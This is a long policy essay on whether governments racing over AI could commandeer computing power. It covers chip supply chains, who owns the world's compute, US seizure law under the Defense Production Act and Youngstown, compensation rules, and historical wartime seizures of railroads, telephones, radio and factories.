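# Government Seizure of AI Computing Power in a Race: Feasibility and Effects on Safety

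## What it means to commandeer compute, and what there is to take

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the chips and data centers that supply it. A government commandeers compute when it forces the owners to give up use or control of it. It might order a cloud company to serve the military before other customers, take over a data center for the length of an emergency, or merge the machines of several AI developers into a single program. Governments have often commandeered railways, mines and factories in wartime. The idea has spread to AI because the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialized chips, and many officials in the United States and China now regard such models as a source of national power.

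A government that believes it is racing a rival will probably want more compute than it has, since governments own little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that companies rapidly expanded their share of total performance while the share of governments and universities shrank. A government also cannot simply buy what it lacks. The Washington think tank CNAS judged in May 2026 that chip production would probably limit the growth of AI compute for at least another year, because new chip plants take years to build. A government in a hurry would therefore have to take capacity from its current users. Whether it could do so is a separate question from whether AI development would become safer or more dangerous as a result.

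### From a priority order to a single state project

Commandeering comes in several forms, listed here from the mildest to the strongest.

| Form | What the government does | What it would look like for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Requires a company to fill the government's order before those of other customers | The operator runs a defense agency's job this week and makes a commercial customer wait |
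| Allocation | Decides who may receive a scarce material, service or facility, and how much | An agency reserves half the site's chips for approved users and rations the rest |
| Compelled contract | Obliges a company to accept an agreement that it would otherwise refuse | The operator must host a military project on terms it had rejected |
| Requisition of use | Takes over the use of property for a time, in return for payment | Officials choose every job the site runs for two years, while the owner keeps title and collects rent |
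| Equity stake | Acquires part of the company, often with votes or a board seat | The operator stays private, but a government shareholder has a say in who gets capacity |
| Full ownership (nationalization) | Transfers the company to the state | Buildings, chips and contracts pass to a public corporation |
| Consolidation | Pools the compute of several developers under one project | The site drops its other customers and works with rival companies' sites on one program |

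The ranking is rough, because an allocation rule that gave the military nine-tenths of a site would hurt its owner more than a ten percent stake that the treasury never used. Ownership and control can also change separately. A requisition gives the government control of the machines without ownership, while a stake may give it part ownership without control. A government could even consolidate compute without any change of ownership, by ordering five companies to run one program's jobs on their own machines. Contracts and stakes count as commandeering only where the company could not realistically refuse. When contracts, stakes, rules and threats accumulate until the state controls companies that remain privately owned, the result is usually called soft nationalization.

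In the United States the milder forms rest mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

### The chain from chip design to electricity

A data center stands near the end of a long chain of production, and a government can seize only the links within its reach.

The supply chain begins with design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations AI requires. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Google calls its TPUs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. But Nvidia has no chip factories, so a government that seized the company would get chip designs, engineers and customer orders, and would still need someone else to make the chips.

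TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Its factories, known as fabs, print circuits onto silicon wafers with equipment that includes lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The fabs produce the logic die, the part of an accelerator that does the calculating. The logic die needs a steady supply of data, which comes from stacks of specialized memory chips called high-bandwidth memory. These stacks sit right beside the logic die, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Packaging joins the memory and logic into a working unit. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan too, as 何 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese press in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

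Logic, memory and packaging can run short independently, and accelerators differ in how much of each they need. An order that doubled a fab's output of logic dies would produce few extra accelerators if memory stayed scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* described the whole semiconductor supply chain as increasingly strained.

Accelerators then go into servers, and servers into data centers, which supply cooling, networking and power. Electricity is the last part of this supply chain and often the slowest to secure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a major American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips. The fastest projects take less time. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate site in Abilene,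 Texas, in thirteen months. The study's financial model of a 100-megawatt American data center estimates that a one-year delay would cost roughly $550 million over the life of the site, compared with $441 million for a doubling in electricity prices. The model's assumptions are contestable, as the paper acknowledges, but the high cost of delay helps explain why a government might prefer to seize a finished site with a power connection, saving about two years, rather than build its own.

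Compute also loses value quickly. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, everything running today would make up less than a third of the total a year from now. A government that took the data centers but lost access to Taiwan would hold a large but aging stock of machines. The main asymmetry in the American position is that the US government has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI data centers and over the leading chip designers, while the factories that supply them are mostly in Taiwan, which China claims.

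### What the machines are doing

Compute is used for training and inference. Training produces a model by having AI chips process huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's question or carry out a task. Largely the same chips can do both, so a government could switch a data center from one to the other, though whoever relied on the site's previous work would lose it.

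Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference, serving around one billion users, and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. A state project that wanted all of OpenAI's chips for a single model would therefore have to cut off the users and stop the experiments through which researchers learn how to train it.

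The two uses have become harder to separate now that AI systems help with AI research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that extra compute can now run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so inference is partly a way of building the next model.

### Who owns the compute, and where it is

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter. These figures cover ownership of the chips, and the buildings that house them may belong to someone else. Still, they suggest that a government would need to deal with only a few companies to reach most of the world's supply.

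OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the best-known models, own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. A government that took over either developer would get staff, model weights and rental agreements, but few chips. Epoch AI measures each leading developer's compute use in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Whose hardware |
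|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its parent company's |

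Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total if Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million is right. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same date, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reaches the same broad conclusion. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and the owners' other products. A state project that pooled only the leading developers' compute would leave most of the world's supply untouched. To get more, it would have to take compute from ordinary businesses.

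Far more AI compute is located in the United States than in any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, drawing on customs records, reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Those shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, while Parrack uses nine to one. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何. The European Union has less than 5 percent, so European governments have comparatively little to seize at home.

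Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The median implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents, so if Beijing had pooled every chip in the country, it would have had not much more compute than OpenAI alone was using.

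The gap between individual sites is wider still. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and combined the implied power supply with data on Huawei's chip sales. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

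According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion across three years.

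Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year and the Apollo moon program 0.8 percent. Relative to the economy, private companies already spend about five times as much on AI as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, so a lack of money is a weak argument for a state project. A government could, however, add the power to decide what all this hardware is used for.

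### How the idea entered debate

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has shaped the discussion from the start. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would eventually run a national project to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho recount. Neither text settled how much private compute the state would take, or by what means. In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models made the question of state control concrete.

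Opinion has since divided. Aschenbrenner and those who agree with him hold that a state project is necessary, because only a government can protect such a technology from foreign spies and keep it under a proper chain of command. Others think several regulated projects would be safer than one, since no single group would then control the most powerful systems. Still others predict that the government will gain control gradually, through contracts, security rules and board seats, with outright nationalization as a last resort. Advocates of restraint want government to keep out of the companies' decisions. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, does not go that far and favors close ties with the developers, but warns that overstepping would slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology. Some supporters of public ownership base their case on democracy instead of security, arguing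 that if AI is going to reshape everyone's life, voters should control it, not shareholders.

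## What the law lets a government seize or direct

A US president would need legal authority to commandeer compute, because federal courts can block an executive order that has none. Most of that authority comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War. Its drafters were thinking of steel and tanks, and lawyers disagree about how its wording applies to cloud computing and AI models.

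### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953 and has kept renewing the rest. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950.

| Title | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders, compelled contracts, allocation | In force until December 11 |
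| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force until December 11 |
| IV | Wage and price controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Credit controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information-gathering, voluntary agreements | Mostly in force until December 11; a few sections have no expiry date |

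Title I contains the main powers of compulsion, and agencies use the priority order most. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services. A defense agency marks its order with a rating and a delivery date, and the supplier must accept it unless one of a few exceptions applies. If the supplier cannot otherwise meet the date, it must postpone other customers' work. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for servers can move a cloud company up the queue at Nvidia. The supplier charges its normal price, and another section of the act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays. Willfully disobeying is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government regularly uses priority orders in defense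 procurement, including for software and IT services.

Title I also lets the president force capable companies to accept new contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under Commerce Department regulations, officials can use this allocation power to make a company reserve capacity for future government orders, tell it to start or stop doing something, or cap the amount of a resource that a program may use. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. It has rarely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Judges have therefore had little occasion to decide how far the power goes.

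The act does set one limit. Before officials can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

Title III lets the government fund companies that expand production of goods essential to defense, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million to fix a given shortfall normally require an act of Congress, but the president can waive this rule in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall. President Trump waived it for a series of energy projects in April 2026. In October the administration announced up to $150 million more for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department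 to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The government could use the same tools to fund power plants or chip packaging.

The government has also used Title III to become a part owner of a company. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, in a deal that would make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service points out that Title III does not explicitly authorize equity investments.

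Title VII allows the president to demand information from companies. The Biden administration used this power, under an executive order since rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Another section of Title VII, which has no expiry date, lets competitors cooperate at the government's request and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. This defense could matter a great deal for consolidation, since companies that willingly pooled their compute would otherwise risk antitrust suits.

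All of these powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which the act defines to include energy production, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. Commentators with quite different politics have noted the definition's breadth. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) suggests that a truly socialist president would do well to read the DPA carefully. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general-purpose economic tool. A president could easily fit frontier AI within the definition.

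The DPA has contained no power to take over a plant since 1953, when Title II expired. Title II had allowed the president to requisition equipment, materials and facilities, or their use, but only when the need was immediate and the government had exhausted every other way of obtaining them on fair terms. The government also had to pay for what it took. If an owner rejected the government's price, officials had to pay 75 percent of it at once, and the owner could sue for more.

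### An expiry date and a reform bill

The surviving powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). On November 30 Congress had still not agreed on what would follow. Senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Title I and Title III will lapse if Congress misses the deadline or passes a stopgap that leaves out the DPA.

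A lapse in the DPA would weaken the government but not end its power to issue military priority orders, which older statutes also support. The DPA lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that based these orders on the older statutes instead. The DPA lapsed again in October and November 2025.

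A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026; H.R. 7688), would extend the Defense Production Act for five years and change several of its powers.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Title I orders | "Necessary or appropriate" to national defense | "Necessary" only |
| Control of a material's civilian distribution | Findings of scarcity and disruption | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency; one-year limit, with a possible 180-day extension |
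| Equity stakes | No explicit rule | Under 15 percent of a company, and only if it cannot raise private equity on reasonable terms |
| Maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Where companies can sue | Ordinary federal courts | Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| Money the DPA fund may carry over each year | $750 million | $2 billion |

The new emergency condition may restrict little, even though it looks like the most important restriction. The Congressional Research Service reads it as applying to Title I generally, but the bill places it in the subsection that today covers only control of civilian distribution, so a court might decide that it doesn't apply to ordinary priority orders. Presidents can also declare a national emergency on their own authority, and dozens of such declarations are in force. Removing "or appropriate" would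 give companies a somewhat better argument in court. The bill would also make the act easier to use by dropping the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold and letting the president waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0. Its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill through an Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 (2026). As of August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

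### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman's seizure of the steel industry remains the main precedent for a president who takes over companies without clear permission from Congress.

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on new contracts. A federal wage board recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it unless the government allowed them a large price increase. The union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. Hours before the strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running their mills as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

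The companies sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered the government to give back the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes permitted seizures at the time, one of them Title II of the DPA, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Its lawyers had called the DPA procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Black also thought the president's power as commander in chief did not extend to seizing private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

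Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by two other justices. He pointed out that earlier presidents had seized property in emergencies, and that Congress had voted for the weapons programs that needed the steel. The workers walked out after the ruling, and the strike lasted 53 days.

Courts today rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

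- **Congress has authorized the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on circumstances more than on abstract theory.
- **The action conflicts with the will of Congress.** The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

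Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set its own procedures for taking property and Truman had bypassed them. A priority order for cloud compute, by contrast, has express authorization. An executive order seizing data centers without a statute would be hard to defend in court. The companies would argue that Congress deliberately gave up the requisition power in 1953. The government could reply that Congress did not prohibit seizure by letting a law expire, so the order belongs in the zone of twilight. Under Jackson's reasoning, I think the companies have the stronger argument, because Congress has left other seizure laws in force, each with its own conditions.

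### The seizure laws still in force

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the law behind the military draft, is the broadest of these. Even in peacetime, the president can order goods from any plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, provided Congress has authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses, fails to deliver on time or insists on an unreasonable price, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and operate it.

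A provision on industrial mobilization in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the military, works in much the same way but applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. It lets officials seize a plant if the owner has refused an order and the plant makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms or other necessary military supplies. The owner receives a fair rent.

Both laws apply much more clearly to a fab than to a data center. They would clearly cover an Arizona fab that refused a military order for chips. Section 18 covers "articles or materials", and a data center manufactures nothing, so a company would argue that running AI models is a service the law doesn't cover. The government might answer that a trained model is an article the data center produces, but no court has accepted that reading.

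Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 may come closer. Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, the government can take control of any "facility or station for wire communication", or remove its equipment, if it compensates the owner. The act defines wire communication to include services incidental to transmission. It is an open question whether that covers an AI data center connected to the internet, because most of what happens inside is calculation and Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs.

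### Four demands on an AI company

The law gives the government very different prospects depending on what it asks for.

If a defense agency demanded priority over other customers for cloud compute, the government would almost certainly win a legal challenge, since it would be buying a service the company already sells, on its usual terms. Very large orders would be harder to defend. An order for a few thousand accelerators would delay some customers, but an order for a million would shut many out altogether. The company could then argue that officials were controlling civilian distribution, which requires findings of scarcity and disruption. But that requirement applies to a "material", and the government could respond that cloud compute is a service.

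A demand to hand over a data center to a state project or a rival developer is harder to defend. The government's best argument is that the president may allocate "facilities" on broad conditions, and the DPA's definition of that term covers buildings and services related to their use. The company would reply that taking possession is requisition, which Congress put in Title II with its own safeguards, and that Title II would have been pointless if allocation already included possession. That reply is strong against an order to surrender the building, but weaker against an order to reserve every accelerator on the site for government work while the owner keeps title and its own staff run the machines. Such an order would give the government most of what it wanted from a seizure.

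In the third case, the government wants an AI model without the contractual limits on its use. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get this from Anthropic, which would not allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Rozenshtein, the government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Commerce Department rules help Anthropic somewhat, because they let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the department directs otherwise. But the DPA lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president deems necessary or appropriate, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language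 arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, another legal analyst whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side was sure to win.

Forcing a company to retrain its model would go further, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker reports that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not normally produce. He disagrees, and argues that Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges are skeptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording, supports him. By default, Commerce's rules also let a company refuse to supply an item or service it does not offer.

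The government could argue that retraining counts as a service, because the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the problem with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge in New York ruled against the FBI because Congress had not conferred the power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA. It would also face a free-speech claim that forced retraining makes a company express values it rejects. That claim depends on whether choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression, which courts have not settled.

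### The duty to pay

Even a lawful seizure costs the government money. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and the Supreme Court has held that this rule covers movable property, which would include chips, as well as land. Compensation is normally fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the government takes property temporarily, it generally owes the market rent.

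The government may owe more if a seizure damages the business. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company lost its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved compensation for the lost value of those customer relationships as well as rent for the plant. A cloud company whose clients moved to a competitor during a seizure would make the same claim. But in *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court ruled that the owner of a requisitioned tugboat could not collect the part of its price created by the government's own wartime demand.

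Developers that rent their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, might get no compensation if the government seized it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The Court denied compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. In 1931, the Court ruled for a paper company that had leased water from a canal at Niagara Falls and lost it when the government requisitioned the power supply for the First World War. It held that the government had taken the company's own property right. A developer's chance of compensation could therefore depend on whether its cloud agreement looks more like a purchase order or a lease of particular machines.

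A rough calculation shows how much the choice of target affects the bill. Assume that the government requisitions the use of one million accelerators for a year, and that the market rent is $2 an hour:

1,000,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $2 = $17.5 billion

Buying a developer instead would cost the government far more. Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, enough to rent the million accelerators for almost 22 years. Doubling the rent to $4 an hour would bring the annual bill to $35 billion, still less than a tenth of the purchase price.

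Buying Anthropic would also give the government the company's revenue, but employees could resign, and the government would have to keep paying rent on the company's roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about $21 billion a year at the same rate. A government that needs compute would pay far less to requisition its use than to nationalize a developer.

Even $17.5 billion would strain the DPA's finances. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's request for 2027 was $30.4 billion, which covered every purpose from chemicals to missiles. The government could take the machines first and let the owners sue, since a permanent federal fund pays court judgments, but officials who knowingly incurred such a debt without an appropriation would risk breaking federal spending law.

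### When the threat is enough

Courts may never test much of this law. Rozenshtein observes that the Pentagon did not need to win in court against Anthropic, so long as its threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Baker notes more generally that a power can give officials enough leverage in negotiations just by being available. Legal uncertainty adds to the pressure, because executives who misjudge an untested clause face criminal penalties. A company that holds out may also lose contracts to its competitors. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the threat became public. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported that Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment to the DPA that would bar agencies from retaliating against AI vendors. The law therefore helps predict which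 orders would probably survive a challenge, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a determined government could get companies to give up.

A company that did resist would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can come within days or not at all. Truman lost his case but still held the steel mills for almost eight weeks, and the mills were in working order when the owners got them back. A court could return a data center just as easily, but eight weeks is long enough for the government to copy a model's weights, and a judge couldn't be sure of recovering every copy.

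## What happened when governments seized working companies

A government that seizes a company still has to run it, whether it wins in court or is never sued. The United States has done this on a large scale twice. In the First World War, it took control of its railroads, telephone and telegraph systems, and radio stations. In the Second World War, it seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to an article in Lawfare. Britain went further in 1943, when it bought out every shareholder of the aircraft maker Short Brothers.

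| Company or industry | Why the government took it | Who ran it afterwards | How long the government kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | War traffic had nearly paralyzed the network | A federal agency under the Treasury secretary | 26 months |
| US telephones and telegraph | Fear of a strike and of spies | Mostly the companies' own executives, under the Post Office | 12 months |
| US radio | The Navy wanted military control | The Navy | Never returned to its main prewar owner |
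| Air Associates (aircraft parts) | Strikes, and a management that defied mediators | The Army, then new managers | 2 months |
| S. A. Woods (shells and machinery) | Management defied a labor ruling | The Army, then a company from Texas | 3 years |
| Salem tanneries | A strike that defied a labor ruling | The Army, with the owners' cooperation | A few weeks |
| Montgomery Ward (retail) | Management defied labor rulings | The Commerce Department, later the Army | 2 weeks, then about 9 months |
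| Short Brothers (aircraft) | Low output | A new board under the existing chairman | Mostly state-owned until 1989 |

### Railroads, telephones and radio

By late 1917, war traffic bound for the Atlantic ports had pushed the American rail network close to collapse. President Woodrow Wilson took it over in late December under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime, and Congress added a detailed statute three months later. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo 2013), the railroads supported the move because they hoped to escape competition. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the new railroad agency. He avoided strikes by raising wages and giving every rail worker an eight-hour day. The agency raised rates by 28 percent, but the railroads still ran at a substantial deficit.

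The statute let the government keep the railroads for up to 21 months after the war. The companies had gained higher rates and the unions higher pay, so neither was in a hurry to end the arrangement. The businesses that shipped freight paid for both and wanted the old regulator back. Wilson returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, and Congress guaranteed the owners a 5.5 percent return on their investment for two years.

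The telephone takeover is closer to the AI case, because it involved a healthy industry whose technology was still developing. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had argued for public ownership for years. In the summer of 1918, telegraph operators were threatening to strike, and Burleson also warned Congress about spies. Supporters called the takeover a precaution, and Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. The House passed the measure 222–4. Wilson signed it on July 16 and used it six days later, though the workers had not struck.

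The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered all officers and employees to carry on under their existing bosses. He came to rely on Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, as a confidential adviser, and in December he handed operations to a board of industry executives. Under its contract with AT&T, the government maintained the company's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes and protected it against claims for damages. Janson and Yoo describe the takeover as closer to a change of management than of ownership.

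It still went badly for the government. Burleson approved rate increases worth roughly $50 million, which angered customers and state regulators. The system lost money anyway, and the Treasury had to pay the companies just over $13 million. In April 1919, telephone workers in parts of New England went on strike. Burleson refused to raise wages on demand and called a strike against the government impermissible. By June the unions wanted private employers again, AT&T had asked for its property back, and the war that had justified the takeover had been over for months. The government returned the wires at midnight on July 31, 1919.

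Burleson also tried to consolidate the industry, which makes this seizure the closest precedent for ordering AI developers to pool their compute. He wanted the wires to operate "as a national system", told competing telephone companies to merge, and approved 34 consolidations. He ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with those of Western Union, its chief rival, Burleson put Western Union in charge of them. In March 1919 he removed Commercial Cable's officers and directors from any role in running the business. He did most of this after the armistice of November 1918. Janson and Yoo argue that his mergers helped AT&T regain its monopoly, so returning the wires did not restore the earlier competition.

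The Navy treated radio companies more harshly. A 1912 law allowed the president to close or control radio stations in wartime, and Wilson invoked it the day the United States entered the war in April 1917. The Navy took over more than fifty commercial stations and closed the rest, along with every amateur station. It also promised to cover companies' liability for patent infringement, which let manufacturers combine inventions that rival patent holders had kept apart. After the war, Congress refused to make naval control permanent. But the Navy believed the British controlled the American Marconi Company and would not let that company take back the industry. At the Navy's prompting, General Electric's top lawyer formed RCA, which had to remain under American control, and American Marconi transferred all its assets to RCA in exchange for stock.

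### American plants in the Second World War

President Franklin Roosevelt began seizing defense plants in 1941, before the United States entered the war. He acted under section 9 of the 1940 draft law, a forerunner of today's section 18 power. He later cited section 9 when he took two Houston plants from the Hughes Tool Company. After a wave of strikes, Congress widened the power in June 1943 with the Smith–Connally Act, which the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes as a measure to keep war production going.

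Air Associates, a small aircraft-parts maker in New Jersey, was one of the first targets. Its managers had repeatedly rejected the findings of federal labor boards, and strikes were delaying deliveries. On October 31, 1941, according to Time, 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets took possession of the factory. Production soon returned to normal. The Army steadied the company's finances with advance payments and pressed the directors to replace its leaders, and the directors fired the president and a vice president. The Army ended the labor dispute and left on December 29, three days after the company and the union signed a contract. Within three months the company had fallen behind again under the new managers the Army had wanted, and it recovered only after the old managers regained control in April 1942.

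When the Navy occupied the Federal Shipbuilding yards in Kearny, New Jersey, it let the company's officers stay nearby. When the Navy handed the yards back, Time reported that the officers had given what the Navy called "damned good advice".

The government gradually began seizing companies for reasons less related to production. In August 1942 the War Department took over the S. A. Woods Machine Company of Boston, which was making shells at full capacity, because it had rejected an order from the National War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes. The company's president and vice president refused to help run the plant, and the Army could not press shareholders to replace them because the two held a controlling interest. The Army brought in the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, to run the plant. Murray ran it until the end of August 1945,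 long after the Army had found cheaper shells elsewhere. The War Department kept ordering shells partly because the lumber industry needed woodworking machines, which Murray was reluctant to make unless it could also keep the more profitable shell contracts. The War Department never again hired another company to run a seized plant.

By late 1943 some of the seized plants made no military goods. The tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, processed leather for pocketbooks, and workers there had gone on strike in defiance of the labor board. John Ohly, a War Department labor official who later wrote *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (2000), the Army's published history of these operations, explained the motive in a memo that December. He wrote that the government "doesn't care about the production of these plants as such" but wanted to show that nobody could ignore the board. When the plants reopened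 under the Army, 82 percent of the workers reported for duty.

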